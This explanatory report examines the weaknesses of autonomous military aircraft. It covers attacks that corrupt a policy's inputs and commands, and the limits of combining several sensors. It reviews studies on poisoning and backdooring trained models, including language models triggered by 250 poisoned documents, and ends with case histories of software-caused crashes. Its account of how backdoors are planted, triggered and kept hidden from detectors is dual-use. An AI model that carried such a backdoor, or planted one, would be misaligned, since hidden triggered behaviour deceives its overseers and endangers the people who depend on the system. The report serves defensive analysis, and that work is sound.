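An attacker can also interfere with a learned policy by corrupting its inputs or outputs. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) studied false inputs in a simulated drone that had to reach a destination while avoiding moving obstacles. The drone's policy used the relative positions of the goal and the nearest obstacle, and the obstacle's velocity. The obstacle data came from ADS-B broadcasts, so an attacker could in principle falsify them by radio. In one attack, the researchers shifted these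 numbers in the direction that would hurt the policy most, much as an attacker alters a picture.

For their defence, they trained several policies against an opponent that controlled part of each action:

a = (1 − α)a₁ + αa₂

a₁ is the action the policy wants, a₂ is the opponent's, and α is the opponent's share. Different values of α produced policies that could cope with different amounts of interference. In flight, the software kept a record of how well each policy had been doing, gave recent results more weight, and switched between policies accordingly. Panda and Guo report shorter routes and more flights without a conflict than with defences that used a single fixed policy. The drone had one task in a simulator, so the result supports the idea of switching but does not show how a combat jet would perform.

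Altered outputs are harder to defend against, because the policy itself works correctly. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated attacks on a quadcopter, a small helicopter with four rotors. The attacker changed commands after the policy calculated them but before the motors carried them out. They compared an ordinary learned controller with ARMOR, a defence against false sensor readings, and with their own system, ASGARD. Each entry below gives the percentage of missions completed, then the percentage that ended in a crash.

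| Command altered | Ordinary controller | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (forward and backward movement) | 18 / 69 | 25 / 57 | 95 / 0 |
| Roll (sideways movement) | 19 / 80 | 23 / 75 | 94 / 0 |
| Thrust (vertical movement) | 61 / 3 | 68 / 0 | 97 / 0 |
| Gain (overall speed) | 64 / 35 | 85 / 14 | 94 / 0 |
| All four | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 67 / 10 |

ASGARD puts a small second network between the policy and the motors. This network receives the command, a prediction of where the drone should be next, and a summary of the drone's recent movements and actions. If these are inconsistent, it replaces the command with its estimate of the intended one. The researchers first trained the network using information about each attack, then trained a version that could work from the drone's movements alone. After training only on attacks on gain, the system still completed 81 per cent of missions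 with altered roll and 96 per cent with altered thrust, but only 44 per cent with altered pitch.

These results assume that an attacker who has broken into the drone's computer can overwrite commands but cannot alter the policy or the second network, which are stored in read-only memory. This assumption favours the defence, because the corrected command must still travel to the motors, and an attacker who could overwrite it on the way would defeat the system.

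Crewed fighters have a similar weakness because they also rely on flight-control software. If an intruder added a steady roll to each command, the pilot might feel it and steer the other way, much as ASGARD does, but would have little chance of countering changes too fast for a person to react to. The danger of altered commands therefore comes mainly from an intruder getting into the aircraft's computers, and much less from a special weakness of trained software.

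### Decoys, camouflage and people

Pilots are easy to deceive too, and armies have always done it. An inflatable tank looks like a real one from the air, and a camouflage net makes a real tank look like bushes. These tricks usually work by resemblance, so many of them are likely to fool a network trained on ordinary pictures as well. Crews also mistake real aircraft for enemies when no decoy is involved.

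An adversarial patch that fools software may not fool a person. Someone looking at Adhikari and colleagues' pictures would see an aeroplane with a colourful square on it, and might notice the plane sooner because of the square. Bruce Draper, who ran a programme on deceiving AI at DARPA, told FlightGlobal that "what spoofs them is different from what spoofs us". He said image software tends to rely on fine texture, such as the ridges on bricks, so disrupting the texture can sometimes fool it. He also said the software can find patterns in data that people find confusing, so it may see through some traditional camouflage better than a pilot.

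People and software make different mistakes, so using both should catch more errors, but only if the person sees the evidence. Adhikari and colleagues describe a system in which software searches drone footage and passes possible targets to an operator. The operator can reject a false target created by a decoy or a pattern, but if a patch hides a real aircraft, the software passes nothing on and the operator doesn't know to look. Human approval of each shot has the same limitation. It can stop an autonomous jet from firing at something harmless, but it can't reveal an enemy that the jet's software has missed.

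A pilot's eyes help only at short range. Beyond visual range, a pilot also depends on software, which turns radar and other signals into symbols on a display. A decoy that reflects radar like a fighter can deceive crewed and autonomous aircraft in much the same way, and neither has a picture of the target to compare with the radar return.

### Would several sensors solve the problem?

Draper suggested combining a camera with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A printed patch has almost no effect on radar, so an aircraft could still detect a vehicle that its camera missed. The combination would make simple printed patches much less useful, especially against jets that find other aircraft mainly by radar and heat. But FlightGlobal reported it as an idea, without test results.

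How much it helps to have several sensors depends on how the software combines their readings. Suppose the readings are independent and the odds that an object is an aircraft start out even. Radar multiplies those odds by four and an infrared sensor multiplies them by three, which makes them 12 to 1. A patch then makes the camera report odds of 50 to 1 against. The combined odds fall to 12 to 50, or a probability of about 19 per cent, so one deceived sensor has outweighed two good ones. If engineers stopped any single sensor from shifting the odds by more than a factor of five, the result would be 12 to 5, or about 71 per cent. The same limit would also reduce the weight given to a camera that was right.

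A simpler rule also involves a trade-off. If the aircraft reports a target whenever any one sensor finds it, the enemy must deceive all of them to hide something, but only one to create a false target. If it requires every sensor to agree, the enemy can hide something by deceiving one sensor, but must deceive all of them to create a false target. Designers can use the first rule for searching and the second for firing, which would suit an aircraft that needs human approval to shoot.

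The sensors also provide different information. Radar may show that something is there and how fast it is moving, while only the camera can distinguish a fuel truck from a missile launcher. If a pattern fools the camera about the type of vehicle, the radar cannot correct the error. An enemy can also jam the radar while using a patch to fool the camera. Having several sensors makes an attack harder, since the enemy must prepare more deceptions and make them work at the same time.

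Another defence is to train the software on expected attacks, but Wu and colleagues report that this takes a lot of computing power and may not stop more sophisticated attacks. The two black-and-white patches that escaped detection also had the advantage of being unlike anything in the training data.

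## Can the software be corrupted before the aircraft takes off?

An enemy who can tamper with an aircraft's software during training can plant a weakness instead of having to find one in the finished product. Data poisoning corrupts the examples or simulated practice used to train the software. It can make the software perform worse in general, or it can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the software encounters a chosen trigger.

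No one has publicly confirmed a case of poisoned software in a combat aircraft in service. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) wrote that hidden triggers were not yet appearing "in the wild" in AI of any kind. Their *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* sums up several years of research on backdoors for IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The lack of known cases offers limited reassurance, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears and a military victim would probably not disclose the attack. The success rates below all come from experiments.

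### From raw data to the aircraft

Trained software passes through many hands before it flies. The stages below are typical of such software in general.

| Stage | What happens | Who could interfere | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensors record real aircraft, or engineers download pictures | An enemy in front of the sensors, or the owner of a public source | None to the military's own computers |
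| Labelling | People or programs mark what each recording shows | A labeller or contractor | An account that can change labels |
| Simulation | Engineers build virtual battles and decide what earns a reward | A developer or supplier of the simulator | The simulator's code or scenarios |
| Training | Computers adjust the network's weights | An engineer, an intruder or the owner of rented computers | The training program or the stored weights |
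| Integration | A company builds the network into the mission autonomy software | A supplier, or someone who swaps the file | The file before its final approval |
| Update | Engineers retrain the network and send out a new version | Anyone listed above, or a thief with the approval key | The same as before, or the key |

Civilian cases show that some of these routes are realistic. Large public image collections are often spread over many web domains, some of which expire. Reese and colleagues describe a 2023 talk in which the researcher Will Pearce pointed out that an attacker could buy an expired domain and replace the images while developers kept downloading from it. The security company Wiz found faults in rented AI platforms that gave it access to customers' private models. An intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. The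 supplier of a combat jet can train its software on a closed network, which would keep out most outsiders but not an employee.

### Worse in general, or wrong on cue

Crude poisoning is fairly easy to notice. If someone scrambles many of the labels, the network learns less and scores badly on pictures the engineers kept aside for testing. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) discuss an earlier experiment in which an attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the data and made a network misread one class of object 99 per cent of the time. They expected developers to reject such a network because an ordinary test would reveal the problem.

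A backdoor leaves ordinary performance alone. Training with poisoned pictures tries to reduce this total:

Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x + t), y\*)

The first sum covers the genuine pictures x with their true labels y. The second covers pictures to which the attacker has added a trigger t and a false label y\*. As before, f is the network and L is the loss.

Suppose an attacker adds 100 false pictures to a set of 10,000. Each shows an enemy fighter with a white stripe on its tail, labelled "friendly". A network that ignores the stripe might give "friendly" a probability of 1 per cent, for a loss of −ln 0.01, or 4.6, per picture and about 460 in all. If it gives the right label a probability of 95 per cent in each of the other 9,900 pictures, they add about 510. One per cent of the pictures therefore produces nearly half of the total loss. Training adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, most easily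 by connecting the stripe with "friendly". The genuine pictures still contribute to the loss, so the network also keeps what it has learned about aircraft without stripes.

The engineers then test the network on genuine pictures that they did not use to train it. None of these pictures contains the stripe, so the network does about as well as an uncorrupted one.

### Stop signs and video games

Gu and colleagues were the first to demonstrate such a backdoor in an image recogniser. They started with handwritten digits and used a few bright pixels in the corner of the picture as a trigger. The poisoned network misread more than 99 per cent of the pictures with the trigger in the way they had chosen. On normal pictures its error rate was 0.48 per cent, compared with 0.50 per cent for a network without the backdoor.

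They then poisoned a detector of American traffic signs, using a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a sticky note. The three resulting networks classified between 90 and 94 per cent of stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for an unpoisoned network. The researchers also stuck a yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

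The traffic-sign backdoor partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network trained on American signs and retrained it on clean pictures of Swedish signs. Its accuracy was then 74.9 per cent without the trigger and 61.6 per cent with it. An unpoisoned network retrained the same way scored 72.7 per cent without the trigger and 70.2 per cent with it. A company that starts from somebody else's network, as many do to save time, can therefore inherit a backdoor without handling the poisoned data.

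Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, did the same to software that learns by practice, which is closer to a program that manoeuvres a jet. They trained programs to play six Atari video games. At regular intervals they added a three-by-three-pixel patch to the screen, and gave the highest reward if the program made a move they had chosen and the lowest for any other move. They altered as few as 20,000 of 80 million screens, or 0.025 per cent. Afterwards the programs made the chosen move 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the patch was present, and played normally when it was absent.

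In the game Breakout, a poisoned program lost a life after an average of 20 to 26 screens with the patch, while a normally trained program shown the same patch lasted 723. One version of the attack changed only the screens and rewards used in training, not the program's moves. Tactical software for aircraft does much of its training in simulators, so someone who supplied a tampered simulator could carry out this version without touching the training computers.

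Kiourti and colleagues tested games with a short list of possible moves, not continuous controls like an aircraft's. Reese and colleagues later reported planting backdoors in programs trained in a simulator with more realistic physics. They also trained programs in a simpler grid world to cross safely but walk into lava when a trigger appeared.

### The 250-document study

Attackers may be able to corrupt a language model, the type of program behind chatbots, by tampering with far less training data than researchers once assumed. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on such attacks, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13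 billion adjustable numbers, and added documents to the training data that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of what it read. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training text. The group found the same pattern when it poisoned only the last stage of training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests.

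The figure of 250 does not apply to aircraft. It refers to documents of about 1,700 tokens (words or parts of words) each, while Kiourti and colleagues needed 20,000 screens for a much smaller program. Language models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can post a page, but an attacker would have to get false radar recordings into a military collection or stage false events for a sensor to record. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not establish whether more complex behaviours need more examples. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the full training that a commercial model receives after it is trained on web text. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

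The finding that an attack depends on the number of corrupted examples, rather than their share of the data, may matter more for aircraft. Nobody has shown this for aircraft yet, but if it also holds for sensor data, a company could not protect a network by adding more clean recordings. A rule such as "less than 0.1 per cent of our data is suspect" would then give little assurance that the network was safe.

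A combat aircraft that used a language model to turn a pilot's spoken instructions into orders could directly inherit a backdoor in that model. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes work by Xie and Wei-Kocsis in which a backdoor in a poisoned language model carried through from ordinary written instructions to a robot's control commands.

### Closer to aircraft

Researchers have planted backdoors in software that reads satellite and aerial images. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) describes blending only the coarse features of a trigger picture into an overhead image. This preserves the details on the ground and makes the change hard to see. The clearest recent measurements of backdoor attacks come from research on driving, robots and ordinary cameras.

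*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) examined software that learns a driving-type task by copying recorded actions, much as tactical software might copy recordings of good pilots. The attacker planted a trigger by altering 2.31 per cent of the data, all from moments when the recorded driver accelerated. The trigger then controlled the software's behaviour about 100 per cent of the time, and when it was absent the software performed about as well as clean software.

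Object detectors are vulnerable to triggers that look completely natural. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack succeeded more often as the share of poisoned training data rose, up to about 0.9 per cent, after which success levelled off. Normal detection remained stable. An equivalent trigger in the air might be two aircraft in an unusual formation, which would just look like odd flying. *BadDet+* (2026) reports an attack that succeeded 97 to 98 per cent of the time on three detectors. An older method succeeded only 29 and 44 per cent of the time on two of them, even though the usual accuracy score collapsed on all three. A low score after an attack therefore does not prove that objects disappeared as the attacker intended.

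Having several sensors should hinder a backdoor attack, as it does a printed patch. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) studies a real mobile robot with a camera and other sensors such as lidar. It assumes an attacker who can add triggers to some of the camera images but can't alter the other sensor data or the rewards. The poisoned software must therefore learn to respond to the trigger even when data from the other sensors looks ordinary.

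### Several suppliers and an enemy who chooses the view

The Air Force has recognised the danger for some years. Lt. Gen. Mary O'Brien, then its deputy chief of staff for intelligence and cyber, warned a conference that if an enemy could inject uncertainty into any part of the process, "we're kind of dead in the water", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Each extra supplier of mission autonomy software gives the Air Force another training system to protect. The Air Force can check that a supplier's program sends correctly formatted commands, but a backdoored program would pass that check. However, having several suppliers lets the Air Force replace a suspect program with a competitor's. It can also run both programs on the same recordings and investigate where they disagree. That comparison fails if both companies began with the same poisoned data or the same pre-trained network.

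If engineers retrain a network after one day's flying and load it for the next day's, they have only a few hours to search it for a trigger that could take any form. They could reasonably release a new map or a corrected rule that quickly but hold back a retrained network for longer tests.

Retraining software on wartime data gives the enemy a chance to corrupt it. An attacker can poison the data a system is collecting without any access to the victim's network, according to Georgetown University research cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Suppose an enemy sends unarmed drones towards a patrol 300 times over several months, and each makes the same double turn before going home. Analysts correctly label all 300 flights as harmless. Software retrained on those flights may learn that a double turn means no threat, and the enemy could then send a drone that makes the same turn but carries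 a missile.

Checking the labels would not help here, because every label is true. But the attack is difficult to carry out, because the flights are expensive and the network may learn to respond to something else the drones have in common, such as their speed. The enemy could send another unarmed drone to see whether the patrol still reacts, but a lack of reaction could have some other cause. Engineers can make the attack harder by limiting how much any one area or month contributes to the training data.

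### What the defences catch

Provenance records list where each recording came from, who labelled it and which networks learned from it. If the record includes a hash, a short code calculated from the file, engineers can detect a picture that somebody replaced later, as in the attack with expired web domains. It doesn't help them detect a recording that was misleading from the start. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public data and pre-trained networks that AI developers rely on.

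A digital signature on an update lets the aircraft reject a file that someone altered after its release. But if an employee poisoned the network before the update was signed, the supplier will unknowingly sign the poisoned version. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes a backdoor that an attacker adds to a control program after training, while someone is obtaining or packaging it, so even a perfect record of the training would not reveal it. The backdoor also evaded two leading defences. Signing the program immediately after training would make such a change detectable, unless the attacker had the signing key.

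Held-out tests, which use data kept secret from the supplier, are good at detecting general damage. They detect a backdoor only if the test cases include its trigger. If a trigger occurs by chance in one scene in a million, a test of 100,000 scenes has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Even if it did, a single wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

Engineers can instead search the network itself for backdoors. They can check its weights for statistical oddities, which is quick and suits small networks, but Reese and colleagues found that this becomes much less effective on large, complex ones. They can also use trigger inversion, which means working backwards from a suspicious output to find an input that produces it. Reese and colleagues' programme built 19,264 networks for its tests, about half of them with backdoors, and trigger inversion was arguably the most successful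 method. It needs far more computing than checking the weights, and many versions are designed to find small patches, so a trigger such as a change of colour across the whole image is harder to find.

Such searches also raise false alarms. Networks that no one has tampered with learn accidental shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, and these can look like planted triggers. An enemy could exploit an accidental shortcut too, so the alarm may still be useful. A more serious limitation is that designers often fitted the detectors too closely to the examples they used for tuning, and a technique that worked for images often failed in other fields.

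Methods for detecting poisoning have worked less well on learned control. Kiourti and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, which searches for triggers, on their poisoned Breakout program. It found something close to the real trigger when the trigger made the program choose one particular move, but failed when the trigger made the program move at random. Another method, which looks for a separate group of poisoned examples, failed even when 10 per cent of the samples were poisoned.

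Engineers may not be able to remove a backdoor after finding it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because repairs may leave part of the backdoor in place and usually reduce the network's accuracy on normal inputs. For a combat aircraft, it is probably safer to go back to an older network or use another supplier's, if the commander can accept the replacement's weaker tactics.

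### People who learned something false

An enemy can also recruit a person. A disloyal pilot can reveal tactics, sabotage a mission or defect with an aircraft, but usually controls only one aircraft at a time. A disloyal engineer could put the same hidden behaviour into every jet that receives the software. Disloyal engineers could also tamper with the flight-control code and mission data files of crewed fighters. Background checks and rules requiring two people to approve a change can make both kinds of betrayal harder.

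Wrong intelligence is the closest human counterpart to poisoned data, a comparison Air & Space Forces Magazine also makes. People, like the network shown the harmless drones, can learn a false association from true events. Egypt repeatedly held military exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked in October 1973, and Israeli analysts mistook the final build-up for another exercise.

Pilots can also train with wrong information about the enemy. In exercises, some pilots play the opposing side, imitating its aircraft and tactics as intelligence officers understand them. If that understanding is wrong, every squadron may practise the wrong response and still score well, because its opponents follow the same mistaken description. Testing software on held-out data has the same weakness when those data come from the same source as the training data.

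A pilot who meets an enemy that doesn't behave as expected can try something else and warn other pilots by radio. An autonomous jet may have no suitable alternative until engineers retrain it. After a mistake, investigators can ask surviving pilots what they saw and why they believed it. They can't interview a neural network, but engineers can replay its recorded inputs thousands of times, removing one feature at a time until the mistake disappears.

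## When the program itself is wrong, does a pilot save the aircraft?

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed just after taking off from a General Atomics airport in the California desert. The jet was a total loss, but General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) reported no injuries. The company and the Air Force investigated together and traced the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). General Atomics changed the software, and flights resumed on 20 May, as a spokesman confirmed in Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*.

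Neither the company nor the Air Force has published the full report, so outsiders know the cause only from one sentence in a press release and a few remarks in interviews. They do know that the fault was in the autopilot, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes is separate from the mission autonomy software that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace supply. Crewed fighters also have autopilot software, so their accidents are a fair comparison.

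### Why the software needs the right weight

General Atomics had an older autopilot with a long record, but it was designed for drones like the Reaper, which fly for many hours and turn gently. David Alexander, president of the company's aircraft division, said the CCA needed a "fighter autopilot" that could make sharp turns without overstressing the jet. Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, describes the new one as a non-linear inversion autopilot. Software of this type contains a mathematical model of the aircraft. It starts from the motion it needs and works backwards to the position of the control surfaces. For the nose moving up or down, a simplified version is

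I·a = M + C·δ, so δ = (I·a − M)/C

where a is the angular acceleration needed, I is the aircraft's resistance to being rotated, M is the turning force that the air already exerts, δ is the angle of the tail surfaces and C is the turning force they produce per degree.

The aircraft's weight and its distribution affect the moment of inertia, I. The position of the centre of gravity affects the pitching moment, M, because lift turns the aircraft about that point. In level flight, the wings of a hypothetical jet weighing 50,000 newtons (about five tonnes) produce 50,000 newtons of lift. If the software places the centre of gravity 10 centimetres from its true position, M is wrong by 5,000 newton-metres. If the tail is four metres behind the centre of gravity, the tail force is wrong by 1,250 newtons. In a turn at four times the force of gravity, the error in tail force is 5,000 newtons.

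An error in weight also shifts the safety limits. An aircraft's stall speed, the slowest speed at which its wings can hold it up, rises with the square root of its weight, so a jet 20 per cent heavier than its software calculates will stall at a speed about 10 per cent higher than the software allows for. Gyroscopes let the software correct small errors of either kind as they appear. Large errors are more dangerous just after take-off, when the jet is slow and close to the ground.

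These values also change during flight as the jet burns fuel and fires missiles. In a test reported in December, a YFQ-42 fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). The missile weighs roughly 160 kilograms, so releasing it changes the aircraft's balance almost instantly. General Atomics has not said how large the error in April was, or whether the software used a wrong formula or received a wrong number.

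Crews have survived take-offs calculated with the wrong weight. In March 2009, the pilots of an Emirates A340 leaving Melbourne used a weight that was 100 tonnes too low. The captain noticed that the aircraft was not lifting off properly and applied full thrust. The tail scraped along the runway, but the aircraft got into the air. However, the error had affected only the pilots' choice of thrust and speeds, and the flight controls still responded correctly.

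### One loss in 43 flights

Alexander told Trimble that the new autopilot had "like 43 flights" behind it, while the standard one had 9.3 million flight hours over nearly 700,000 sorties. If the crash is one loss in exactly 43 flights, the estimated loss rate is 1/43, or 2.3 per cent. One event says little about the true rate. An exact 95 per cent interval leaves out any rate so low that even one loss would have been surprising, and any rate so high that only one would have been:

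- At the lower limit p, the chance of at least one loss is 2.5 per cent: 1 − (1 − p)⁴³ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.06 per cent.
- At the upper limit p, the chance of no more than one loss is 2.5 per cent: (1 − p)⁴³ + 43p(1 − p)⁴² = 0.025, which gives p = 12 per cent.

The data are therefore consistent with a loss rate anywhere from one in about 1,700 flights to one in eight. The assumption of 43 flights is also uncertain, because Alexander was speaking in June, after flights had resumed, and may have counted some with the repaired software. If only 30 flights came before the repair, the estimated loss rate rises to 3.3 per cent and the upper limit to 17 per cent.

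Neither interval applies to the repaired autopilot, because it has at least one fewer fault. If software makes n flights without a loss, its loss rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Another 43 flights without a loss would therefore show only that the rate was below about 7 per cent.

The old autopilot's 9.3 million hours provide much more evidence, but only about that autopilot. Alexander did not say how many crashes it had caused. Even if it had caused none and its code had never changed, the same rule would put its failure rate below about one in three million hours.

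### What testing cannot show

Three million hours is still short of the standard for software on which lives depend. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Software doesn't wear out, but its inputs keep changing, so a hidden fault produces failures at what look like random moments. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure and the software receives K inputs an hour, the chance of a failure within t hours is

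P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

The target failure rate corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that average to 114 years.

Butler and Finelli used results from an earlier experiment to project how long it would take to reach the target by repairing each fault. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years, because the rarest faults take the longest to appear.

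Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that the majority produce. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, at least two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that verifying independence at very low failure rates would take the same impossible amount of testing.

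Computers are far cheaper now, and a million simulated copies running together would cut the ten billion hours to about 14 months. But they would measure the software's reliability only in the simulator. If the simulator contained the same wrong formula for the centre of gravity as the autopilot, every simulated flight would go well despite the error.

A better objection is that an uncrewed jet does not need an airliner's reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every one. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also accepts that some reliability claims have scientific support, but calls the levels "relatively modest". If the Air Force wanted no more than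 one loss from software in 100,000 flight hours, it would need about 300,000 hours without such a loss to show that it had met the target. Military Times reports that the Air Force expects to buy more than 150 CCA by the end of the decade. If 150 jets each flew 200 hours a year, the test would take ten years, and nobody could change the code during that time, whereas the Air Force wants to be able to change some of its software overnight.

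The Air Force can still learn much from early crashes. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages its fighter programmes, told Defense One that the mishap supported its policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. The Air Force ordered production jets in June, ten weeks after the crash and four months ahead of schedule. Helfrich has a point, since the fault appeared over a desert and not in a war. But the faults that remain after testing will be the rarer ones, and a pilot would have to deal with those.

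### Crews that got home

In February 2007 a group of F-22s flying from Hawaii to Japan crossed the international date line, and their computers failed. Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force general, said on CNN that the pilots lost navigation, fuel information and some of their communications. They tried to restart the systems without success. The aircraft still flew normally, and in the clear weather the pilots could see their tankers and followed them back to Hawaii. In bad weather they might have been in serious trouble. Engineers supplied a fix within about two days. An autonomous jet could also follow a tanker, but only if its designers had prepared it to do so and its cameras and computers were working.

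The information was more confusing for the pilots of Qantas flight 72. On 7 October 2008 their Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots received many warnings, including stall and overspeed warnings that couldn't both be true. The captain was flying by hand when the nose suddenly dropped. He pulled back on the stick, got no response for a moment, and then levelled off. The nose dropped again a few minutes later. The crew never identified the source, but they declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth. The dives injured more than 100 people.

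Australian investigators found a flaw in how the flight-control computers filtered the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When a false spike arrived, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike arrived just as that period ended, they accepted it and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The investigators knew of only one accident from this flaw in about 28 million flight hours on A330s and similar A340s, so test flights were very unlikely to reveal it. The crew deserves credit for the landing, but it also helped that the false commands were brief. If the commands had lasted, the captain could not have overridden them in time, because his stick worked through the same computers.

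### When the controls stop responding

On 9 May 2015, a new Airbus A400M military transport took off from Seville on its first flight. Somebody had accidentally erased data that the control software for three of its four engines needed to interpret measurements of torque, the twisting force in each engine. Soon after lift-off, those three engines stuck at high power. When the pilots moved the power levers to idle, the engines slowed and then stayed at idle whatever the pilots did. The aircraft hit a power line and crashed, killing four of the six people on board. Leaving the levers alone might have given the crew more time. But they had received no cockpit warning on the ground that data were missing, so they had no reason to expect that they would be unable to increase power again after reducing it.

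Two F-35As have been lost in a similar way. In October 2022 one was approaching Hill Air Force Base in Utah when it flew through turbulent air left by the jet ahead. The turbulence disturbed the sensors that measure how air flows around the aircraft, and the flight-control software began calculating for conditions that did not exist. The jet was close to the ground when it stopped responding properly to the stick, and the pilot ejected safely.

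The second loss, at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska in January 2025, shows that a pilot may not be able to save the aircraft even with plenty of time. Water in the hydraulic fluid had frozen and turned the nose wheel to one side. The pilot circled for about 50 minutes on a call with Lockheed Martin engineers, then twice touched the runway briefly to try to straighten the wheel. By then ice was also keeping the main landing gear from extending fully. Sensors there indicated that the jet was on the ground, so the software switched to its taxiing control rules in midair. The pilot lost control and ejected. Air Force investigators listed the decisions made on the call among the contributing causes, and noted that Lockheed had warned nine months earlier of trouble with these sensors in the cold. With better information, the people on the call could have avoided the second touch on the runway,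 but nobody could have recovered the jet after the software switched.

The YFQ-42A case is probably closer to these than to the F-22s or Qantas 72. Its fault was in the software that moves the control surfaces, and it had only just left the ground. A pilot might have felt something wrong during the take-off run and stopped, but no published account describes a warning sign. If there was none, having a pilot on board would have lost its main benefit and put a life at risk.

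### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both aircraft had a program called MCAS that could lower the nose automatically by turning the whole horizontal tail. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. When that sensor failed, the program pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds, stopped when the pilots countered it with switches on the control wheel, and started again five seconds after they released the switches. On the Lion Air flight in 2018, the captain countered it more than 20 times.

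The cockpit gave those pilots misleading information. The failed sensor also set off a stall warning and made the two sides of the cockpit show different speeds. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. Here the interface made a software problem worse because it hid what the program was doing and gave the pilots other problems to solve.

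The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With an off-duty pilot helping in the cockpit, they used switches to turn off the electric motor that moves the tail, flew on by hand and landed in Jakarta. Their report left out part of what had happened, and the next crew took the aircraft without knowing it. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told pilots about the switches. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used them in 2019, but at high speed they could not move the tail back by hand, so they restored power to the motor. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

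A pilot can rescue an aircraft from its own software if there is a way to disconnect the faulty part and the pilot knows about it early enough. An autonomous jet has nobody aboard to disconnect it, so its designers would have to foresee the need for a monitor that does.

Pilots probably save aircraft from software failures more often than these cases suggest. Crashes get long investigations, but a pilot who resets a computer and carries on may never report it. F-35 pilots often have not reported such resets.

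### Bugs in open-source autopilots

Makers of combat jets keep their code secret, but anyone can read the code of PX4 and ArduPilot, two autopilots that many small drones use. *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) found 569 confirmed bugs that developers had fixed among 8,560 closed reports on the two projects, and classed 168 of them as characteristic of drones. It sorted these 168 into eight types by cause: wrong limits, wrong mathematics, mismatches between software and hardware, steps in the wrong order, mishandled parameters, poor hardware support, uncorrected sensor data, and values not set at the start.

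The effects could be severe. One drone flew away because the developers had not checked a calculated speed against its limit. Another plummeted when its user nudged the stick during landing. A vertical take-off aircraft couldn't leave the ground because it was running the landing detector for a different type of drone. In one case the code looked sensible, but a pressure sensor needed a temperature reading first, which was stated only in its data sheet. Wang and colleagues described individual cases but did not measure how often drones crashed, and they could study only bugs that somebody had noticed.

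Noticing an error in the program is hard because often no single correct answer exists to check against. Two different flight paths may both be acceptable, and a path that is right in calm air may be wrong in wind. Of the 25 drone-specific bugs in the PX4 autopilot that took over a week to fix, 22 involved hardware, so reading the code alone was not enough.

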